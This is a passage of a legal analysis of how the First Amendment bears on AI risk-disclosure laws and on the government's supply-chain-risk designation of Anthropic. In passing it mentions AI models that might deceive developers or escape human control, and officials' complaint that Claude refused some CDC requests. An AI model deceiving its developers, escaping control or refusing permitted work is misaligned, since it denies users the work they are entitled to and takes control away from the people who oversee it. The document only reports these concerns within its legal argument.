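Both examples are more factual than a forecast of catastrophe. A neighbour who learns how much of a chemical a factory releases can also move away or ask the factory to release less, whereas moving does not protect anyone from a pandemic. A bystander would mainly use a catastrophic-risk report to press the developer or the government to act, which makes the bystander a participant in politics.

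**Voters** have the interest that Meiklejohn cared about most. They can't sensibly decide whether to tighten, relax or repeal AI rules if only the developers know what their tests found. *Virginia Pharmacy* gives this argument some support, because the Court wrote that commercial information also helps people form opinions about how to regulate the economy. Relying on voters' interest presents the state with a dilemma, because the more the disclosures matter to political debate, the less they may look like commercial speech. But a price or a test result can be useful to voters and still be commercial speech.

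Yet if a state defended its law mainly as a way to improve the debate about AI, the reports would look like compelled contributions to that debate, and *McIntyre* and *Riley* would be much closer precedents than *Zauderer*. *Citizens United* upheld disclosure to help voters, but only for groups that had chosen to spend money on election messages, which a developer does not do by releasing a model. Answers to questions that matter to voters are also often controversial for that very reason. Branum warns that a required statement about existential risks to humanity in a developer's terms of service might count as neither factual nor uncontroversial.

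Even though its law is about mass deaths, California would therefore do better to defend risk summaries as information for the people who use and build on the model, and to treat their value to voters as an additional benefit. Courts have given consumers a firmer claim to compelled information about a product than they have given citizens who want to decide whether anyone should be allowed to sell it.

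## Government limits on what developers may say about risk

Readers' interests are easiest to assert when a government stops a willing speaker from reaching them. Some developers want to speak about the dangers of their models, and officials can interfere by fining a developer for a false statement, asking a court to forbid publication, applying pressure in private, or punishing the company after it speaks. Courts use a different test for each. In 2026, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had punished Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for what it said in public.

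### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. A statement is excused only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. A developer could therefore face a penalty for sincerely but carelessly telling the public that its model could not help anyone make nerve gas.

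The ban extends beyond the documents that SB 53 requires, so it could reach an interview or legislative testimony. It also covers exaggeration. A company that invented an alarming test result to make its model seem powerful would break the same rule as one that hid such a result.

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is the main obstacle to applying the ban that widely. Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005. The Supreme Court struck down the act by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected a general rule that false statements are unprotected. He thought other people could expose such lies, for example by checking a public database of recipients. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied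 a more flexible test but also thought Congress should have targeted lies that were likely to cause real harm. In 2013 Congress replaced the act with one that covers only lies told to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

SB 53 is narrower than the Stolen Valor Act because it covers only material statements by companies about their own models and practices, and excuses reasonable mistakes. California could readily defend applying it to a developer that misleads customers about a product, because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. Applying it to a chief executive's essay on whether the company's models could escape human control would be harder to defend. A court would probably treat the essay as speech on a public question, and California would have to show why rebuttal by critics was not enough. The state would have a good argument if the false claim concerned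 test results that only the company had, since critics would lack the evidence to rebut it.

The act also requires less proof of the speaker's state of mind than fraud law does. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who kept 85 per cent of the money they raised for a veterans' charity and had allegedly misled donors about how much the charity would receive. The Court stressed that the state would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead. SB 53 does not require proof of either knowledge or intent. If the speech were not commercial, a court might require something closer to fraud before allowing a penalty.

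Predictions raise a further problem, because nobody can show that a forecast of catastrophe was false when the developer made it. One approach comes from *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. On that reasoning, "we believe the risk is low" would be misleading if the developer did not disclose that its own testers had reported the opposite.

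The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business claims nationwide. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect what they buy or do. The commission does not have to prove intent, and it expects companies to have evidence for an objective claim before they make it. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which had advertised 98 per cent accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text. According to the FTC, the tool was 53 per cent accurate when tested on general text.

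The FTC could act for the same reason against a developer that advertised a model as unable to help with biological weapons without having tested it. The FTC's power is less suited to claims that matter mainly to bystanders, because a claim is deceptive only if it could influence consumers. SB 53 doesn't require a statement to be connected to a purchase, so it covers more statements but is also easier to challenge.

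### Orders not to publish

The Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints, orders that forbid speech in advance, are unconstitutional. Such an order may keep the public from ever seeing a company's statement, while a fine comes after publication, when a court can examine what the company said.

The leading case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, had copied the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American involvement in Vietnam, and given them to reporters. The government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing them, arguing that publication would harm national security. Seventeen days after the first article, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban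 on publication, and all nine justices wrote separately. Lawyers most often quote Justice Stewart, who would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country build a bomb sooner. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a history of past decisions, partly because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions and partly because readers could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. The government dropped the case before an appeals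 court ruled, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine then published the article.

If a developer's risk report described how its model had helped testers overcome an obstacle to making a virus more contagious, the government would have a better case than it had against the newspapers, because the harm could be enormous and irreversible. But it would struggle to show that publication would "surely" cause "immediate" harm, as Stewart required, because someone would still have to find the passage, obtain the materials and do skilled laboratory work. Judge Warren in effect accepted less certainty because the possible harm was so great. A higher court might not, particularly without a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear weapon design but not viruses.

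Any order blocking publication would also have to be limited to the dangerous passage. The finding that a model can help someone make a weapon is useful in a debate about AI policy, even if the instructions for making it add little. If the government tried to suppress the finding, perhaps because it would alarm people or embarrass an agency, it would be in much the same position as when it failed to block publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971.

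Officials and developers will probably agree about most recipes, and SB 53 lets developers redact them. A government can also ask developers to withhold information without ordering them to. In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu strains that could spread between ferrets. The journals delayed publication. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared with their methods. An AI developer could receive a similar request without the public learning of it, so the public record is a poor guide to how often this happens.

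Developers can also sign away some of their freedom to speak. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. He had published a book without that review, and the Court let the government take his profits from it, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. A developer that tests its models with classified information may have to make similar promises, and would then find it hard to argue that the First Amendment frees it from them.

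### Pressure without an order

Officials can often restrict speech without going to court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court treated the scheme as unconstitutional censorship, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore veiled threats from officials.

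*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the office created by the RAISE Act. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups such as the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and urge others to avoid it, but they may not coerce others into punishing or suppressing its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo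 was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

Under *Vullo*, an official may call a developer and argue that a passage in its risk report is wrong or needlessly alarming. If the official adds that the department will soon decide on the company's contract, a court would probably see a threat. Many calls will fall between these two cases, and the developer has to decide whether to sue a regulator it will deal with for years. If the developer cuts the passage, readers who never saw it would rarely have standing to sue after *Murthy*.

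### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

The main case about retaliation against an AI developer began with a contract between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Most of the facts here come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

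That autumn, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He discussed both subjects in a published essay and a newspaper interview.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said the department would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

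The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and told all military contractors to stop doing any business with it. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes that let the department exclude risky suppliers.

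**The government's case** starts from its responsibility for soldiers' lives. Nobody can fully determine why a large AI model behaves as it does, so a military buyer has to trust the company that trains the model and supplies new versions. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that a model could have hidden biases and that its supplier might disable or alter it during an operation. Officials pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael also said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to its restrictions, which would work poorly in combat.

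The government also objected in principle to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supported the government, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argued that a supplier of critical military technology creates real uncertainty when it reserves control over its lawful uses.

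Anthropic answered that it could not reach or change a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new model before using it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the military operation, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government did not dispute Anthropic's account of the technology. By the summer, it was relying instead on the risk that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

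### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the two statutes provide for review in different courts. In California, it challenged the two social media directives and the designation under a 2010 law on national security systems. It challenged the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in a passage reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. The order restored the situation that existed before 27 February. It did not require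 the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

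Judge Lin gave her final ruling on the merits on 27 August. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

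The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic had met this test. The government had argued that statements connected to contract negotiations were not protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, relying partly on *Vullo*, because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on military AI and not just one contract. On motive, she relied heavily on officials' written statements. Michael had complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

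Judge Lin also thought the government's later behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process, and that the 2010 law covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to make military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

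The D.C. Circuit ruled differently on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the department's decision. Anthropic had been "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy.

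The wording of the 2018 act helped the government because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, while the 2010 law requires an adversary. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the company's reasons. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with threats like foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

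| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The ban on federal use, the order to military contractors, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
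| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won 2–1 on 25 September |

### Speech or refusal

The courts disagreed mainly about the government's motive. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that declining to take part in something is not by itself speech, so punishing a company for declining does not automatically violate the First Amendment. The article cites officials' own words, such as Hegseth's complaint about "corporate virtue-signaling", as better evidence of an illegal motive.

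The timing of Hegseth's ultimatum helps the government because he threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused. He also made the threat conditional on a contract term, so Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by accepting the term. Judge Lin answered that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. She also noted that government lawyers had claimed a risk of tampering regardless of the contract's terms, which implied that agreeing would not have prevented the designation. But the lawyers' claim is better evidence of the government's position in court than of what Hegseth would have done in February.

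Judge Lin's argument from the breadth of the sanctions is more convincing. A failed negotiation is a reason to buy from somebody else, but it does not explain why the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why a shipbuilder could not use it to write marketing copy.

The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower action, an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which is closer to an ordinary buying decision. That explains part of the difference. But Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says that both cases rested on the same facts and record, and that the majority found no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. That finding is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaints about the press, unless the majority meant only the company's general views on AI. A holding that the department would have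 excluded Claude anyway would have been easier to defend.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation (petition quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it thought the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until a court changes either result, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts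 under the 2018 act, but Judge Lin's injunction blocks the wider sanctions.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act could also affect what developers write in their risk reports. If training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, the department could use a developer's published account of its safeguards as evidence for excluding it. The department would still have to show a reasonable national security concern, and a model's refusal to help make nerve gas is unlikely to be one. But a developer that sells to the military now has a reason to describe its models' limits vaguely, even though SB 53 requires it to publish any general restrictions on their use.

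Judge Lin's ruling protects a company that publicly criticises the government's position in a contract dispute. The department can still choose another supplier, and the judge did not decide whether the government also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint.

Even the government's freedom to stop buying from a company is limited. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a rubbish collector who had criticised a Kansas county, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work because of their speech. Courts weigh that protection against the government's interests as a buyer. Judge Lin thought this more flexible test did not apply to sanctions as broad as those against Anthropic, but that the company would win under it anyway. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer would not say whether it could cancel a contract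 solely to stop criticism of the President. Judge Lin wrote that the law already forbids this. But a supplier would have trouble proving such a motive if officials let its contract expire and, unlike Trump and Hegseth, posted nothing about it.

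## Duties to manage risk and the line between conduct and speech

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for what it said or for what it refused to do. A developer that challenges a risk law has to make a similar distinction between speech and conduct, because SB 53 and its counterparts regulate what happens inside the company as well as what it discloses. If a duty regulates conduct, the state usually needs only a rational reason for it. The distinction is hard to make in an industry where most of the work is producing and exchanging information.

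### How the Supreme Court separates them

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) arose after some law schools restricted military recruiters because they opposed the ban on openly gay people serving in the military. Congress responded by withholding federal funds from universities that gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. An association of law schools argued that this compelled speech, since schools would have to send emails and post notices for the recruiters. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the law regulated what schools did and that an email giving the time and room of an Army interview was incidental to that. Chief Justice Roberts compared the law to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which makes an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign but still regulates hiring.

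The schools also argued that turning recruiters away expressed disapproval of the military. Roberts replied that someone who saw a recruiter interviewing off campus could not tell whether the school objected or had run out of rooms. If explaining an act were enough to make it speech, anyone could escape regulation by talking about what they did. A developer therefore can't turn a security procedure into speech by announcing that it reflects the company's values.

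*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is more helpful to companies. (It is unrelated to the mercury-lamp case, which involved the same Vermont attorney general.) Data companies bought pharmacies' records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug manufacturers used them to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The state argued that it was regulating trade in a commodity. The Court ruled against the state 6–3, noting that creating and sharing information generally counts as speech. Vermont let researchers use the same records, so the restriction depended on who wanted to use them and what they wanted to say. Justice Breyer dissented, viewing the law as ordinary regulation of commerce.

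In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a New York law that banned surcharges for paying by credit card but allowed discounts for cash. A hairdresser could charge $10 in cash and $10.30 by card, but couldn't advertise the price as $10 plus a 3 per cent surcharge. The appeals court had said the law regulated conduct. The Supreme Court held that it regulated speech, because it didn't limit what the hairdresser could collect and controlled only how she described her prices. By contrast, a law fixing the price of a sandwich would change the price listed on a menu only incidentally. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether New York's law was valid.

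Some conduct, such as burning a draft card at a protest, communicates a message by itself. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may restrict such conduct for reasons unrelated to the message if the rule serves an important interest and limits expression no more than necessary.

A rule about conduct can affect speech considerably and still not count as a rule about speech. In 2022, over Judge VanDyke's dissent, the Ninth Circuit let California apply its strict test for who counts as an employee to people who knock on doors for political campaigns. A firm that supplied such workers had stopped operating in the state because of the cost, and it complained that direct salespeople got an easier test. According to Mondaq's *This Week At The Ninth*, the majority thought the exemptions from the strict test depended on workers' occupations, not on what they said.

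### Testing a model

None of the three risk laws prescribes a test, though a large developer must carry out whatever testing it promises in its own framework. A later law could directly require developers to test whether each new model can break into a simulated company network.

A challenger would start from *Sorrell* and argue that a duty to test is a duty to create information, because testers write prompts, record answers and grade them. Grading may also involve judging what an answer says. The Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to compulsory assessments of harmful content in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), even though companies could keep the assessments confidential.

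The state would answer that crash tests and drug trials also exist to create information, and that manufacturers have no free-speech right to skip them. Vermont stopped companies from using information because of the marketing it would support, whereas a duty to test leaves the developer free to draw its own conclusions. In the conflict-minerals case, the manufacturers did not raise a First Amendment objection to investigating their suppliers.

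The state should win on the network test because the result describes something the model does. The state would have much more trouble requiring developers to test whether a chatbot's answers about immigration are balanced, since they would first have to decide what counts as balanced.

### Writing a policy and following it

The duty to write a framework is closer to speech, even before anyone publishes the document. A challenger's best argument comes from *Expressions Hair Design*. SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk or list the safeguards a model needs, just as the New York law in that case didn't limit what a hairdresser could charge. The challenger would argue that because California leaves the conduct to the company, it regulates only how the company describes that conduct.

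California would point to the duty to implement and comply with the framework. A New York hairdresser could change her prices whenever she liked, but a large developer that breaks its framework may owe up to $1 million. The framework therefore sets rules for conduct, and officials can use the written document to check whether the company followed them. Federal workplace-safety rules use written plans in the same way. When they require a plan for fires and other emergencies, employers generally must put it in writing, though those with ten or fewer workers may explain it aloud.

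California's answer works better for the parts of a framework that guide people's daily work, such as a rule about who may copy a model's weights. It works less well for a paragraph on whether AI systems might someday deceive their developers, unless that paragraph leads to a test or a safeguard. If a court struck down the duty to comply with the framework, the duty to write one would also become harder to defend, because the law would then require little more than writing on subjects the state chose.

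The duty to follow the framework raises a different problem. Suppose two developers run identical tests and release equally dangerous models. One had promised in its framework to hold back any model that crossed a certain threshold. The other had promised only to discuss such results with its board, and did so. California could fine the first but not the second. A challenger would say that the fine punishes speech, because the two companies made the same decision and differ only in what they wrote.

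The best precedent for the state is *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Dan Cohen, who worked for a Minnesota candidate, gave reporters damaging court records about an opponent after they promised not to name him. Two newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not bar him from suing over the broken promise. Minnesota's law applied to everyone who makes promises, and the newspapers had set the terms themselves. Companies that behave identically likewise have different duties if they signed different contracts.

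But no law had made the newspapers promise anything, whereas SB 53 makes a large developer write a framework. California can reply that the developer picks its own threshold and may change it later by publishing the new version with its reasons, and this reply should usually be enough. It would be much weaker if the Attorney General kept rejecting modest frameworks until a company promised more, because the state would then be enforcing a promise it had in effect written.

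### Admitting an outside auditor

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require a large developer to open its records to an independent auditor every year. A challenger might compare the auditor to the consumer group in the billing-envelope case, since the company has to accommodate a possible critic. The challenger could also argue that engineers will write less frankly about a model's dangers if an outsider will read their notes, although that argument depends on whether such notes have any protection of their own.

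Illinois would rely on *FAIR*. In that case, law schools had to admit military recruiters despite opposing the military's policy, and the Court thought students could tell a school's views from a visitor's. Similarly, an auditor who reads files and interviews staff doesn't make the developer say anything. Many listed companies have had to let independent accountants examine their books since the 1930s, and courts treat this as ordinary business regulation.

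The comparison with recruiters has a flaw, because the recruiters did not write a report on the law school that the school then had to publish. But SB 315 makes publishing the audit report a separate duty, so a court could block publication and still allow the audits. The auditor's findings might then at least reach the company's own board. The state's position would weaken if it told auditors to assess whether a developer took catastrophic risk seriously enough, since a company could then pass only by changing its opinion.

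### Protecting employees who report danger

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Nor may it forbid such reports by contract. When someone uses a large developer's anonymous reporting channel, the developer must also send that person monthly updates on what it has done in response.

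A developer might argue that it has a right to choose the people who help to form its message. A law firm made a similar argument in *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), after a woman sued it for refusing to make her a partner. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument because the firm had not shown that considering her on her merits would stop it from contributing to public debate. The argument would probably also fail for a developer that dismissed an engineer for calling the Attorney General. The state would argue that dismissal is conduct, as every law against workplace retaliation treats it.

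The act also makes developers tell these employees about their rights, which is compelled speech on a small scale. A challenger could cite *National Association of Manufacturers v. NLRB* (2013), in which the D.C. Circuit struck down a federal rule that required employers to display a poster about the right to join a union. The court relied on a labour statute that protects employers' speech, but used First Amendment cases to interpret it. Many employers campaign about unions, whereas a notice explaining how to report a danger is more like the minimum-wage posters that employers have displayed for decades.

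A better objection is that SB 53 seems to be content-based, because deciding whether a dismissal violates it requires knowing what the employee said. A recent Ninth Circuit decision about workplace meetings makes this objection worth taking seriously.

### What a company tells its own staff

California's SB 399, which took effect in January 2025, barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings held to convey the employer's opinion on religious or political matters. "Political matters" included elections, unions, legislation and regulation, so the law would have covered a meeting about an AI bill. The penalty was $500 per employee for each violation, and employees could also sue. Three business groups challenged the law, and a federal trial judge in Sacramento blocked it in September 2025.

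Judge Tallman (2026), writing for a unanimous panel in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, upheld that injunction on 29 October. California had argued that SB 399 regulated only conduct, namely disciplining workers for their absence. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s Captive Audience Ban on Ice*, the court answered that one could identify a violation only by looking at what the employer said at the meeting. A company could discipline a worker for missing a talk on sales targets but not one on a ballot measure. The law was therefore content-based and had to pass strict scrutiny.

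California also argued that employees are a captive audience because they depend on their employer for a living. Tallman found that courts had accepted such arguments only where the government was managing its own property or neutrally regulating the time, place or manner of speech. The ruling is preliminary, but it could have a wide effect because four of the nine states in the circuit have similar laws, according to Legal 500's *Ninth Circuit Holds That California’s Captive-Audience Ban Violates The First Amendment* (2026).

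The chief executive of an AI developer could therefore hold a compulsory meeting to tell safety engineers why the legislature should repeal SB 53. California probably couldn't use a law like SB 399 to protect engineers who didn't attend. The company would still have to run its anonymous reporting channel, because that duty applies regardless of what the executive says. A law that let employees skip any meeting outside working hours would probably also be valid.

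The right to address employees doesn't include a right to threaten them. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court held that an employer may give its views on unions as long as it does not threaten reprisals. By the same reasoning, the executive may insult the Attorney General but may not warn employees that they will lose their jobs if they contact him.

*Gissel* also helps to explain why SB 53's protection for whistleblowers should survive the meetings case. The employer's own message triggered SB 399's ban, whereas an employee's report triggers SB 53's limits on how the employer may respond. The employer can still tell staff that the report was wrong. Laws against workplace discrimination have long protected employees who complain about it, and courts must also read the complaint to apply those laws. But the state's position would be much weaker if it penalised managers for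 telling staff that people exaggerate the dangers of AI.

### Whether designing a model is itself expression

Developers can also argue more broadly that building a model is a form of expression, so a rule about how to train it or what it may answer is like a rule about what a newspaper may print. If courts accepted this argument, many duties would count as regulation of speech rather than conduct.

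Their main authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Court sent the two social media cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion also explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. A platform that removes some posts and promotes others according to its own standards is compiling speech, as a newspaper editor does, even if other people wrote the posts and software applies the standards. Texas therefore could not make the platforms rebalance their feeds. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, called this part of the opinion non-binding because the Court hadn't needed it to decide the cases.

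In a footnote to the majority opinion, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and ignore any independent standard for content. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, went further in a separate opinion. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool itself determines what is hateful. Alito raised a related doubt about systems whose decisions even their own programmers can't explain.

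Lower courts have not settled these questions. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for children, and in December 2024 a trial judge refused to block that restriction because NetChoice had not shown that most or all such feeds were expressive. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice lacked standing to bring this claim for its members because the claim required them to participate individually. The court did block a rule that hid "likes" from minors by default, because that rule depended on content. A developer that wants to extend *Moody* to its model may therefore have to produce evidence of how its staff shaped the model's answers.

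Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model's outputs are generally not speech. A large language model predicts which words are likely to follow the ones it has received, and on their account it does so without meaning to communicate anything. They reason that there is no speech without a speaker, so users have at most a weak First Amendment right to receive the output. They accept that courts have treated source code as speech, but point out that a model isn't made of code. They make an exception where a developer directs a model to produce a particular output, but not where the developer only adds a minor filter.

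That exception may cover more than they intend. Companies now train models extensively to adopt a certain tone, refuse some requests and handle political questions in a particular way. When a model gives the answer its developer trained it to give, the intention can come from the developer, just as the intention in a character's lines comes from the novelist. The argument from intention is more convincing for answers that nobody at the company planned or foresaw, which probably make up most of what a chatbot writes.

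Sunstein, whose argument about readers' rights doesn't require AI to be a speaker, also argues that speech the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as extortion or false advertising, remains unprotected when a machine produces it. A state could therefore probably require developers to keep their models from producing such speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, a Florida trial judge let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

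Even if courts fully accepted the developers' theory, developers would still have some duties under SB 53. Newspapers have full First Amendment protection and still have to obey fire codes and labour law. Similarly, a duty to secure a model's weights or protect a whistleblower does not regulate the model's output. The theory would matter more if a state dictated which requests a model must refuse, a choice SB 53 leaves to the developer.

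### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205 came closer to dictating how a model should behave. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it was a substantial factor in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and health care. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $20,000, according to Baker Botts.

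In *X.AI v. Weiser*, xAI objected to the law's disclosure duties and also argued that complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", according to the complaint quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. The company might have to add guardrails, give some training data more weight, or change how Grok decides what to include in an answer. xAI argued that each of these steps would alter the model's speech, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. The company also claimed that the law burdened users' right to receive information, was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and denied equal protection.

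Besides *Moody*, xAI relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. But Colorado had agreed that the websites were expressive, whereas the two sides here would dispute whether Grok's outputs are xAI's expression.

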